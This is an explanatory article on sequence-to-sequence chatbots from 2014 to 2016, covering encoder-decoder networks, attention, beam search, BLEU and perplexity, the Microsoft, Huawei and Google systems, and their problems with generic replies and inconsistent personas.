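# Sequence-to-sequence chatbots of 2014 to 2016 and the start of personality research in neural dialogue

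## How a sequence-to-sequence model reads a message and writes a reply

A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is a neural network that reads one sequence of words and writes another. Researchers developed the design for translation, such as from English to French. In 2015, groups at Microsoft, Huawei and Google trained it on conversations instead, using messages as the input and people's recorded replies as the output to learn. The resulting chatbots wrote fluently but had two persistent faults. They answered many messages with something like "I don't know", and they contradicted themselves about who they were. For example, a chatbot could name one home town and then a different one a question later. In 2016, attempts to fix the second fault led to the first neural dialogue models with a persona, meaning a character with its own background facts and manner of speaking.

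Earlier chatbots took their sentences from people more directly. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that scanned a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it using hand-written rules. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant, and a sentence without a keyword usually got a stock remark. Social media later made it practical to store replies instead. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, used posts and comments from Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter. For each new message, their system fetched candidate pairs of post and comment, scored each pair on several measures of fit, combined the scores using learned weights and returned the comment from the highest-scoring pair. The top choice was suitable 64% of the time. Such a system returns sentences that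 people wrote, but in answer to different messages.

### From message to reply

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, published in September 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google described the model that later chatbots copied. It joins two recurrent networks, one to read and one to write. A recurrent network works through a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A standard network loses its whole state after every example (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015, *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*), so it is poorly suited to sentences, where each word depends on the ones before.

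Networks work on numbers, so the model first turns each word into a vector, here a list of 1,000 numbers. These values start random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Sutskever and colleagues covered the 160,000 most frequent words of the input language and the 80,000 most frequent of the output language, and replaced every rarer word with the same "unknown" symbol.

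The encoder then takes in the words one by one. In the plainest kind of recurrent network, each step computes

h(t) = f( W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) )

where x(t) is the vector of the current word, h(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous word, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a function that squeezes each result into a fixed range. The new state mixes the current word with whatever the old state held.

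Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal, which training passes backwards from the output, tends to fade over many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) adds a memory cell whose content carries over from one step to the next by addition, which preserves the signal. It also has gates, values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every word, to control how much enters and leaves the cell. Most later versions include a third gate that can clear the cell. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) gives the example of a network that must remember "he" until it has produced "himself", and can then forget it.

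Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a lighter unit with two gates, now known as the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Its update gate z blends old and new:

new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate state

The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate for the new state. Cho and colleagues could not get meaningful results with ordinary ungated units.

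After reading the last word, the encoder passes its final state to the decoder, which has no other access to the message. The network of Sutskever and colleagues had four layers of 1,000 LSTM cells, and its final state was 8,000 numbers whether the message had three words or fifty.

The decoder is a second LSTM that starts from those 8,000 numbers. It computes a score for every word in the output vocabulary and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A search procedure picks a word, and the decoder takes that word's vector as its next input and computes probabilities for the following word. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sentence marker, and the reply is complete when the search procedure picks it. The marker also lets the model assign probabilities to replies of any length.

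Write v for the encoder's final state and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the words of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product of next-word probabilities:

p(reply | message) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) × p(end | v, y₁, …, yₙ)

Suppose the message is "What colour is your car?" If the decoder gives "Blue" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, and gives the end marker 0.9 after it, the reply "Blue" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The multiplication involves no approximation, since the probability of any reply is the product of each word's probability given the message and the words before it, including the end marker. Only the individual next-word probabilities are estimates.

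### Training on recorded replies

The model learns those probabilities from examples. Sutskever and colleagues used 12 million pairs of English and French sentences and adjusted the weights to maximise the average of log p(translation | source) over all the pairs. This method, called maximum likelihood, makes the recorded outputs as probable as possible given the inputs. For very simple models, it amounts to counting. Neubig gives the example of a tiny text in which "i" occurs twice, once before "am" and once before "study", so the maximum-likelihood probability of "am" after "i" is one half.

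This network has 384 million weights, and no such shortcut exists for a network that size. Instead, the training algorithm takes a batch of pairs, calculates which small change to each weight would make the recorded words more probable, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Sutskever and colleagues went through their data seven and a half times, which took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

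This objective rewards a model for matching how often each reply follows a message in the training data. If seventy out of a hundred people answered "How are you?" with "Fine", the model scores best by giving "Fine" a probability of 0.7. The objective has no term for whether a reply is informative, truthful or consistent with the model's earlier replies.

### Choosing the words

A trained model gives probabilities for each possible next word, and a search procedure uses them to produce a reply. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step, which is fast but can miss the most probable reply. In the earlier example of the question about the car, suppose the first word is "I" with probability 0.6 or "Blue" with probability 0.4. After "I", the reply could continue in many ways ("I forget", "I sold it", "I think it's blue"), and the most probable continuation has a probability of only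 0.3. After "Blue", the reply ends with probability 0.9. Greedy search chooses "I" and produces a reply with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the reply "Blue" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam search keeps several partial replies at once. At each step it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the B most probable results. With a beam of two, both "I" and "Blue" remain after the first step, and the search finds the reply with probability 0.36. Finished replies leave the beam and go into a ranked set, the N-best list, from which a system can take the top entry or choose by some other rule. Beam search can still miss the best reply, because with a vocabulary of 80,000 words, a beam of two examines 160,000 extensions at each step and keeps only two.

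A better search does not always give better text. Each added word multiplies the output's probability by a number below one, so short outputs have an advantage, and Neubig notes that a wider beam is better at finding them. A common fix is to divide the log probability by the output's length. For dialogue, Neubig also suggests drawing each word at random according to its probability, so that the same message does not always get the same reply.

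### Perplexity and BLEU

Researchers of the period relied on two automatic scores. One of them, perplexity, measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of real text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words a person actually wrote. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, but the score involves no generated text, so a model can have a good perplexity and still write dull replies.

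BLEU scores the output itself. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes it as measuring closeness to one or more human translations. It finds the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the output that also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. If the reference is "he ate an apple in the garden" and the output is "he ate an apple in the kitchen", six of the seven words match, as do five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four runs of four. The score is about 0.81, which papers usually write as 81. The output "a man had some fruit outdoors" is fairly close in meaning but scores 0 because none of its words match.

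For translation this crudeness turned out to be tolerable. Papineni reports correlations with human judgement of between 0.94 and 0.99 across four language pairs.

### The translation results

The encoder-decoder idea predates September 2014. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) cites a forerunner from 1997. *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, 2013) is the nearer source and already used the same product of next-word probabilities. Its decoder was recurrent, but its encoder was convolutional, meaning it built up the sentence by repeatedly combining neighbouring words. Sutskever and colleagues objected that such an encoder loses the order of the words, although Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had found that shuffling the source words made perplexity significantly worse. In June 2014, Cho and colleagues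 made both the encoder and the decoder recurrent.

Both groups used their networks to assist other translation systems rather than to produce full translations. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom measured their network's perplexity and used the network to re-rank lists of translations from another system. Cho and colleagues used theirs to score pairs of phrases inside a conventional phrase-based system, which builds translations from a large table of matching fragments. This raised the system's BLEU score from 33.30 to 33.87.

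Sutskever and colleagues let the network write the whole translation. On a standard English-to-French test, their best system reached a BLEU score of 34.81, against 33.30 for the phrase-based system, without phrase tables or any other built-in knowledge of how the two languages correspond. That score came from an ensemble of five networks, trained from different random starting points, whose predictions the system combined at each word. A single network scored 30.59, well below the phrase-based system, and the best conventional system on the same test scored 37.0. A wider search helped only modestly, raising the ensemble's score from 33.00 with greedy search to 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve.

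The encoder read each English sentence backwards, while the French stayed in its normal order. For a single network, this raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. Sutskever and colleagues said they had no complete explanation, but their best guess was that reversal helps by bringing the first words of the two sentences close together. If the encoder reads "a b c" and the decoder must write the matching words "A B C", each word is three steps from its partner. If the encoder reads "c b a" instead, the distances become one, three and five. The average is the same, but the first pair is now adjacent, so training can learn that link before the longer ones. Neubig adds that the trick assumes two languages with similar word order, such as English and French. A question and its answer do not match word by word in this way, so the argument for reversal is weaker in conversation.

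Bahdanau and colleagues, also in September 2014, went after the fixed-size vector itself, which they suspected of being a bottleneck for long sentences. Their encoder keeps one vector for every input word, made by reading the sentence in both directions, so that each vector reflects what comes before the word and what comes after. Before writing each output word, a small additional network scores every input position against the decoder's current state. A softmax turns the scores into weights α that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

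c(i) = α(i,1)·h(1) + α(i,2)·h(2) + … + α(i,T)·h(T)

where h(1) to h(T) are the vectors of the T input words and i is the position of the output word. This mechanism is attention. It helps with cases as small as "the man", where French needs "l'", "le", "la" or "les" depending on the noun that follows, and the weights can take in both English words at once.

Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75. The model without attention got worse quickly as sentences grew longer. In one example, it correctly translated the opening about a doctor's right to admit a patient to hospital, then strayed from the source's meaning and rendered "status as a health care worker" in French as a state of health. The attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words even beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. Still, the single reversed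 network of Sutskever and colleagues, which was much larger and used a fixed vector without attention, scored higher than the best attention model here (30.59 against 28.45) and had little trouble with long sentences.

Transformers, a later design that keeps attention and drops the recurrent units altogether, have since replaced these networks in nearly all language systems.

### One message, many good replies

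The model isn't specific to translation, and adapting it to conversation required little more than training it on pairs of messages and replies. The task is very different, however, because replies to the same message can vary widely in meaning, while a sentence usually has a handful of good translations that share a meaning and many of their words. Ji and colleagues print a Weibo post by someone on a first day in Hawaii, watching the sunset from a balcony with a large glass of wine. Seven people replied. One asked for photos, another asked how long the trip would last, and a third asked when the traveller would be giving a talk. A fourth wanted to come along next time, and a fifth was doing the same thing at that moment and asked about the hotel. Another complained of still being in the lab writing code, and the last was stuck in an airport eating chips because the flight to Honolulu was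 late.

All seven are good replies, but they have almost nothing in common. In the English versions that Ji and colleagues give, "Please take me with you next time!" shares no words with "Enjoy it & don't forget to share your photos!", so either would get a BLEU score of 0 if the other were the reference. A model trained by maximum likelihood has to divide probability among all seven and countless others, which leaves each specific reply with a small share. This is one suspected reason why the early chatbots fell back on replies that suit almost any message.

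Sutskever and colleagues argued that training on translation tends to make the encoder capture meaning, because a translation is close to a paraphrase of its source. A reply is hardly ever a paraphrase of the message, so training on conversation has much less of this effect.

Some of the seven replies also depend on facts missing from the post. The question about the talk makes sense only to someone who knows that the traveller is there for a conference. The complaint from the lab and the report from the airport depend on where the person replying is. A network trained on such pairs receives the post but no information about who replied, so it learns to produce both the lab worker's reply and the stranded passenger's from the same input, as if one speaker could give either.

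## The first neural reply systems: Microsoft on Twitter and Huawei on Weibo

Researchers treated replies as translations of messages before the sequence-to-sequence model existed. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) tried this with phrase-based translation, the standard method at the time. They collected about 1.3 million Twitter conversations and used the first tweet of each as the "foreign" sentence and the second as its translation.

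### Why replies translate badly

A phrase-based system starts with word alignment, which identifies the corresponding words in each training pair, such as "house" and "maison". The system then collects matching fragments into a phrase table, with a probability for each match. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into fragments found in the table and combines their translations. A separate language model, built from counts of short word sequences, gives higher scores to combinations that read fluently.

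Alignment programs find few reliable word links between tweets and their replies. Ritter and colleagues counted an average of 1.7 per Twitter pair, compared with 14 per sentence pair in French and English news text. Some exchanges do line up, such as "what time u get out?" and "i get off at 5", but many don't. One person challenged anyone still awake to "name 3 kevin costner movies that dont suck" and got the answer "easier question please", which responds to the challenge as a whole but has no word that corresponds to one in the tweet. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes much the same point, that the link between a message and its reply mostly lies above the level of words. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, add that whole stretches of a message may have no counterpart in the reply, whereas a translation should normally convey each piece of information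 exactly once.

Most of the links the software did find were between identical words, because a tweet and its reply are in the same language and often share a few words. An unmodified system therefore repeated much of the tweet it was answering. Given "I'm slowly making this soup ...... and it smells gorgeous!", it repeated the sentence but changed the ending to "you smell gorgeous!"

Ritter and colleagues replaced word alignment with a significance test. They paired every fragment of up to four words in a tweet with every such fragment in its reply, and tested which pairs occurred together more often than chance would explain. The top five million went into the phrase table. They also removed pairs in which one fragment contained the other, and penalised any remaining overlap between the tweet and the reply. The strongest pairs include real exchanges, such as "wish me luck" with "good luck"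 and "i love you" with "love you too", but also words that are merely associated, such as "potter" with "harry" and "swine" with "flu".

To test the system, the researchers asked three online workers to compare two replies to each of 200 tweets. The majority preferred the translated reply to a retrieved one in 64.5% of cases when the retrieval system looked for a similar old tweet and returned its answer, and in 59.3% when it looked for an old answer that resembled the new tweet. The majority preferred the translated reply to a random common reply, such as "lol", in 88% of cases, and to the actual human reply in about 15%, after the researchers had removed human replies that ignored the tweet. In one case where the workers preferred the system's reply to the human one, the tweet was from someone who wanted to go to a bonfire. The system produced "that does sound fun bonfire i wan na go !",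 while the human had written "did my tweet bring that upon you ? hehe".

### Microsoft's network for the previous turn

The translation system used only a single tweet as input, without the earlier conversation. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) give an example of a conversation that ends in "good luck", which makes sense only because an earlier tweet mentioned "your game". Adding earlier tweets to a phrase table would make it enormous, and most of its entries would be based on only one or two examples. The group, mostly at Microsoft Research and including Dolan, used a neural network instead.

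Their data consists of triples, in which user A writes a tweet (the context), user B answers it (the message), and A replies (the response, which the system learns to generate). They gathered 127 million triples from three months of Twitter in 2012, filtered out the noisier ones, and trained their networks on 4 million of the remaining 29 million.

The encoder is much cruder than the one Sutskever and colleagues built for translation. It reads a "bag of words", a list that records which words occur and ignores their order, so "is it good" and "it is good" look identical to it. A few layers of ordinary, non-recurrent network compress the list into a vector k of 512 numbers. The decoder is a plain recurrent network without gates, and it uses the same update as before with one extra term:

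h(t) = f( W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + k )

x(t) is the vector for the latest word of the reply. This decoder receives k again at every word, whereas the translation model's decoder receives the message only at the start. Repeating k helps because a decoder without gates would otherwise tend to lose information about the message in a long reply.

Sordoni and colleagues built two versions. The first, DCGM-I (for "dynamic-context generative model"), pools the words of the context and the message in one bag, so the network's input doesn't show which tweet a word came from. DCGM-II uses a separate bag for each and joins their vectors inside the encoder. They built the second version because a response usually depends more on the message just received than on the tweet before it.

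Either network could have written replies on its own, since its decoder gives a probability for every possible next word, but Sordoni and colleagues used it only to re-rank replies from an older system. That system produced up to 1,000 candidates, and the network scored each one by its probability given the context and the message. One set of candidates came from a phrase-based translation system in the style of Ritter and colleagues, and another from a system that retrieved real tweets. Each candidate's final score was a weighted sum of the network's score and a few others, with the weights tuned to give the best BLEU score.

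### The Twitter test set and its results

To get good test conversations, the group had three workers rate each of about 33,000 triples on a five-point scale and kept those with an average of at least 4. They randomly split the remaining 4,232 triples into 2,118 for tuning the weights and 2,114 for testing. Microsoft (2015) released both parts as lists of tweet IDs, so the text has to be fetched from Twitter.

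BLEU needs reference replies, and a real conversation supplies only one. For each test triple, Sordoni and colleagues searched their data for up to 15 other exchanges with a similar message and a similar response, and asked people whether those responses would also suit the new conversation. Responses with an average rating of 4 or better became extra references, which brought the average to 3.58 references per triple. The extra references help, but they were chosen for their similarity to the original, so a good reply that says something different still scores nothing. In *ΔBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) found a rank correlation of at most 0.34 between ordinary BLEU and human ratings on an extended version of this test set.

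The BLEU scores are low compared with translation. When Sordoni and colleagues scored each human reference against the others, the references got only 6.08, while random tweets got 0.33. The following table gives the scores of the main systems. "Word matching" means eight simple counts of the words and phrases that a candidate shares with the context and with the message.

| How the candidates were ranked | Candidates from translation | Candidates from retrieval |
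|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3.60 | 1.51 |
| Original system + word matching | 3.98 | 3.41 |
| DCGM-I | 4.26 | 3.36 |
| DCGM-II | 4.11 | 3.37 |
| DCGM-I + word matching | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| DCGM-II + word matching | 4.38 | 4.24 |

On the translated candidates, either network alone beat the full translation system with word matching added. Some of that gain is probably fluency, as Sordoni and colleagues suggest, because the recurrent network models English better than the translation system's counts of short word sequences do. The retrieved candidates are a cleaner test because people wrote them, so they are already fluent. On these, the networks alone did no better than word matching, but combining the two gave a clear gain. Keeping the context and the message in separate bags of words made no consistent difference.

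Human judges also slightly preferred the neural system. Five workers compared each pair of replies. DCGM-II with word matching beat translation with word matching by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.5). On the retrieved candidates, the margin was 2.3 points. Human replies beat translation with word matching by 13.6 points, so on this measure the network closed about a ninth of the gap between the older system and people.

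Sordoni and colleagues described the system's replies as often plausible but tending to be "generic or commonplace", and noted that longer ones tended to contradict themselves or the conversation. One sample reply reads "i know, i don't trust you, i love you too! thank you". In another conversation, user A says "good, but angry!" and B sympathises. The system, answering as A, then produces "i hope so too, i'm not angry!!" A's earlier tweet was in the input, but a bag of words doesn't record who was angry, and the training objective didn't include consistency between A's statements. Sordoni and colleagues attributed such contradictions to the lack of any mechanism for representing the speaker's intent or keeping the speaker's sentiment consistent. They left the problem outside the scope of their work and expected it to remain a significant challenge.

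Letting a stronger network write the replies itself did not immediately improve results on this test set. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, later trained a plain sequence-to-sequence model with four LSTM layers on 23 million Twitter triples. It scored 4.31, slightly below the 4.44 of the re-ranked translations. Its replies were also far more repetitive, with a distinct-2 (the number of different word pairs in the replies divided by the total number of words) of 0.107, against 0.358 for the re-ranked system.

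This result needs some caution, since the older system had about twice as much training data, by Li and colleagues' figures. They also point out that the raters had selected the test conversations partly for interest, which works against a model that gives dull replies. Varied replies can also be poor, as when the re-ranked system, in a conversation about walking in hot weather, answered "it's too hot for you to get up to honey" and went on to something about frozen yogurt. Still, a phrase table ties a reply, however clumsily, to particular words in the message, which a network that writes freely does not do.

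### Huawei's Neural Responding Machine

In March 2015, Shang, Lu and Li at Huawei presented the Neural Responding Machine, a network that wrote its own replies. Lu and Li had worked with Ji on the retrieval system for Weibo, and the new system learned from the same kind of material. It reads one post and writes one comment, without using earlier turns.

The Weibo training data contained 4.4 million pairs of post and comment, with about 20 comments for each post, so there were only some 220,000 different posts. In the Twitter data each message came with one response, but on the Weibo data the network trained on the same post repeatedly, each time with a different comment as the correct answer.

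The group tried three encoders, all recurrent:

- The global encoder gives the decoder one fixed vector for the whole post, much as in the model of Sutskever and colleagues.
- The local encoder uses attention over the words of the post, following Bahdanau and colleagues.
- The hybrid encoder does both, so the decoder receives the summary of the whole post along with the attention-weighted mix.

Both are useful for a short post that mentions a fever. Attention can pick out "fever" when the model is choosing a word about health for the reply, but the model needs the whole sentence to tell whether the writer is complaining or joking.

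The researchers took 110 new posts, averaging 12.5 words, and had five judges label each reply. A reply was "suitable" if it was clearly natural and appropriate, and "unsuitable" if it had errors of grammar or logic or had little to do with the post. It was "neutral" if it would fit only in a particular situation, or if it was so general that it would fit almost anywhere. For comparison, the researchers used a retrieval system and a phrase-based translation system.

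| System | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, hybrid encoder | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Phrase-based translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

The judges rated the hybrid above the local encoder and the local encoder above the global one, each by a small but statistically significant margin. The global encoder scored about the same as retrieval. The local encoder's advantage is a little surprising if replies do not align with messages. In 2018, Gao and colleagues judged that attention had been somewhat less effective in dialogue than in translation because of this lack of alignment. Weibo comments may suit attention well, since many pick up one word of the post, as "Keep up your vegetarian diet" does in reply to a post about someone's first day as a vegetarian.

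The translation system came last by a wide margin on Weibo, whereas Ritter and colleagues and Sordoni and colleagues had both found translation better than retrieval on Twitter. The studies differed in language, data and retrieval system. The Twitter retrieval systems ranked old tweets by word overlap alone, while the Huawei one weighed several kinds of evidence. The Huawei group attributed the translation system's failure to the data, arguing that posts paired with many different comments are not equivalent to sentences paired with translations.

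The ranking at the top of the table is less certain, because the judges often disagreed. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for every system except translation, where it was 0.448 because broken grammar is easy to agree on. The hybrid's lead over retrieval was statistically significant (p = 0.003). But the test seems to have counted each judge's label separately, and five labels on the same reply are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

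The bigger problem is the neutral category. The Huawei group's headline result, that over 75% of the replies were acceptable, counts both suitable and neutral replies. A program that answered every post with the same fluent, all-purpose remark would score 100% on that measure, because the judges' instructions classed such replies as neutral. On a scale of 2 points for suitable, 1 for neutral and 0 for unsuitable, it would average 1.0, slightly more than the retrieval system's 0.98 but less than the hybrid's 1.16. The evaluation therefore penalized generic replies very little, and it did not separate them from replies that were specific but depended on the situation.

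The researchers had also removed trivial comments from the training data, so their networks had fewer bland examples to learn from. They still observed that the networks tended towards general replies and rarely produced details such as names and dates. They presented this partly as a strength, because it helped the networks avoid a mistake the retrieval system had made. That system had answered a post about a spring outing with an old comment addressed to WenShan, someone unconnected to the post.

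The network's less probable replies were more varied. For the new vegetarian's post, the researchers ran a beam search that kept 500 partial replies, and printed the best result for several different first words. One reply said to eat up to have enough energy for a diet. Another asked whether the writer would like to be healthy and live long, and continued "If so, follow me on Weibo." The network had learned to write like a self-promoter as well as like a friend, and could do either in answer to the same post. For future work, the group suggested giving the decoder an extra signal for the user's intention or sentiment, so that someone could control which kind of reply it gave.

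### Who was first

Published accounts disagree about which of these systems opened the field. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (Mathur and Singh, 2018) credits Google, describing the model in *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) as the first end-to-end trainable model that generated a new reply from the input sentence alone, without hand-crafted features. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015) puts the Huawei group first, followed by Sordoni and colleagues. Gao and colleagues credit all three groups with the first fully end-to-end neural approaches to conversation, although two of them, Gao and Galley, were part of the Microsoft group.

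Sordoni and colleagues submitted their paper on the Microsoft system on 4 December 2014 and presented it on 1 June 2015. Huawei's system dates from March 2015 and Google's from June. Vinyals and Le, who built Google's system, cite both others as earlier work on dialogue with recurrent networks. The account that puts Huawei before Microsoft probably goes by when each system became public.

Sordoni and colleagues claimed that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use a neural network for open-domain response generation. That is fair if choosing among existing replies counts as generation, but they list "direct generation from neural network models" as a next step in their conclusion. Of the three groups, Huawei's took that step first. Its model came three months before Google's and also fits Mathur and Singh's description of the later model, since it learned from pairs of posts and comments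 and wrote new sentences from the post alone. Google's model was new mainly in its training data, which Vinyals and Le took from film subtitles and IT help desk chats.

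## Google's Neural Conversational Model of 2015

Vinyals and Le reused the design of the translation network they had built with Sutskever. Their model takes the previous sentence or sentences of a conversation and outputs the next one. It has no keyword rules, templates, or separate component for working out what the user wants.

During training, the decoder takes as input the previous word a person wrote, even where the network gave a different word a higher probability. When it generates a reply, it has only the words it has already chosen to continue from. Vinyals and Le describe choosing these words by greedy search and mention beam search as an alternative.

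Google's researchers trained one model on chats from an IT help desk and a much larger one on film subtitles. For comparison, they built n-gram models, which predict each word from how often it followed the previous few words in the training text.

| | Help desk chats | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 30 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 923 million tokens, in 62 million sentences |
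| Speakers marked | Yes | No |
| Input in the sample conversations | The conversation so far | The latest line only |
| LSTM layers | One, with 1,024 cells | Two, with 4,096 cells each |
| Vocabulary | 20,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Perplexity of the network | 8 | 17 |
| Perplexity of the n-gram model | 18 | 28 |

The network beat the n-gram model on both sets, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from using the message. The n-gram model for the subtitles uses only the previous four words, so after the first few words of a reply, its predictions no longer depend on the message. A recurrent network that never received the message might also have beaten it by being a better model of English. Vinyals and Le give no figure for such a network.

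Vinyals and Le also tried adding attention to the subtitle model, but it did not significantly improve perplexity even on the training data, perhaps because replies align poorly with the messages they answer.

### The help desk model

The help desk data came from a chat service where specialists guided customers through computer problems. A typical chat was about 400 words long. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses, and added markers to show who was writing and when the turn changed.

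In one sample session, a tester reported trouble with a VPN, a secure connection to a company's network. The model generated questions about the tester's operating system, the error message, and whether the tester was at home or at work. It then generated a web address with a suggestion to log in there, and the tester replied that the connection now worked. The page at that address contained information about VPN access, but the session was simulated, so the advice wasn't tested on a real fault.

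Another session, about a crashing browser, went less smoothly. The tester said the computer ran Linux, but one of the model's later replies was "is it windows xp or windows 7?", even though the earlier answer was part of its input. The model also generated an offer to take remote control of the computer and, soon afterwards, the message "its done", although it could only produce text. Another reply, "shd i reboot the machine", sounds more like the customer than the specialist.

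### Film subtitles as conversation

The subtitles came from OpenSubtitles, a collection that researchers had prepared for translation. Tiedemann (2007), in *OPUS-corpus news*, announced an early version and warned that most of the files had been scanned from DVDs and often contained character-recognition errors. Lison and Tiedemann (2016), in *OpenSubtitles2016*, corrected these errors automatically, but only after Google had run its experiment.

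The more serious problem for a chatbot is that subtitles don't show who is speaking. Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it. If a character says "I can't stay. My train leaves at six," the network learns the second sentence as another person's reply to the first. Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, warn that a model trained this way may learn to continue the user's turn instead of replying to it. The next line may even come from a different scene or show, as *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) points out.

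Nobody seems to have measured how many of Google's training pairs were real exchanges. Meng, Mou and Jin (2017), in *Hierarchical RNN with Static Sentence-Level Attention for Text-Based Speaker Change Detection*, criticised the assumption that consecutive sentences come from different speakers. They counted speaker changes in CNN talk-show transcripts, which, unlike the subtitles, name the speakers. The speaker changed at only 25% of sentence boundaries. The share in films is probably higher, because talk-show guests tend to give long answers, but a large part of the subtitle data must still be people continuing their own speech.

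Existor's *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) contains a rough test of how well subtitles pair questions with answers. Existor, which runs the popular chatbot Cleverbot, turned lines of conversation into vectors to see whether simple arithmetic could link questions to answers. For example, subtracting "what is your name" from "frank" and adding "how old are you" should give something close to an age. Cleverbot's own conversations scored 21% on this test, while the subtitles scored at most 3%. Existor devised the measure itself and was offering its data to other developers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

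Lison and Bibauw tried to reduce the noise. They matched subtitles with film and television scripts to recover the speakers' names, then selected 95,624 pairs in which one person answered another and neither mentioned a fictional character by name. They used these to train a network that weights every pair in the full collection, so that better pairs count for more in training. A retrieval model trained with these weights picked the true reply out of ten candidates 47% of the time on film dialogue, up from 44% without them. Their test with human judges was inconclusive.

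### What the subtitle model could answer

Despite the noise, the subtitle model gave sensible answers to many simple questions. It answered that a cat has a tail, has no wings and cannot fly. Asked how many legs a cat has, it replied "four, i think", but it then said that a spider has three and a centipede has eight. It answered that two plus two is four, but gave "seventy-two" for ten minus two.

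In these examples the model nearly always gave the right kind of answer. It answered questions about quantity with a number, and it used "she" for Cleopatra and "it" for England. The content of its answers was less reliable. "Four" is correct for the cat and the sum, but it is also a common number, and the errors on the spider and the subtraction suggest that the model was not counting or calculating.

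Vinyals and Le wrote that the model could "remember facts, understand contexts, perform common sense reasoning". They argued that it did more than look up answers because most of the questions, apart from greetings and basic personal ones, were not in the training data. The model could not have copied answers to those exact questions, but the data could still have contained many close variants. Some of the model's apparent memory also came from information given in the same input as the question. For example, it answered "david" to "my name is david. what is my name?", but it would not have received the name if the user had given it one turn earlier.

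The longest sample conversation is about morality. The tester repeatedly asked for a definition, and the model gave replies such as "i don't have ethics" and "you're not a cop". It agreed that morality and ethics are the same ("yes, sir"). It replied "be a man!" when told "be moral!", and "and how i'm not in the mood for a philosophical debate" when the tester claimed to be enjoying the discussion. Four of its 19 replies contain the words "i don't know". Microsoft researchers soon measured how often a model of their own gave such replies.

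### The comparison with Cleverbot

The first version of the paper, in June 2015, contained only perplexities and sample conversations. A revised version in July added a test with human judges. Vinyals and Le picked 200 questions, collected answers to each from the subtitle model and Cleverbot, and asked four people to choose the answer they preferred or declare a tie. A result counted if at least three of the four agreed.

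| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Neural model preferred | 97 |
| Cleverbot preferred | 60 |
| Tie | 20 |
| No agreement among the judges | 23 |

The neural model won about 62% of the questions that had a winner. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a thousand.

The judges' criteria are less clear. Asked "What's thirty plus forty?", the neural model answered "Sixty?" and Cleverbot answered "What should we talk about?" The judges could not agree on which was better, since one answer is wrong and the other ignores the question. The test also included no human answers, so it did not measure how close either system's answers came to a person's.

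The single-question format put Cleverbot at a disadvantage. Vinyals and Le call it a rule-based bot, but Existor describes something closer to the retrieval system that Ji and colleagues built for Weibo. Cleverbot stores what its users type and reuses it as replies to other users. It chooses a reply by comparing the whole current conversation with about 279 million stored exchanges and looking for the best overlap, so a single question gives it almost nothing to compare.

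Judging each question separately also cannot show whether a chatbot's answers are consistent. A chatbot could claim one profession in answer to question 12 and another in answer to question 90, and win both comparisons. Later researchers still compared replies in pairs but often gave the judges more context. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), for instance, the judges can see earlier turns of the conversation before they choose.

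### A lawyer and a doctor

Vinyals and Le list two drawbacks of the subtitle model. Its answers were short, simple and sometimes unsatisfying, and it had no consistent personality, which they thought was perhaps the more serious problem. In their example, the model answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor".

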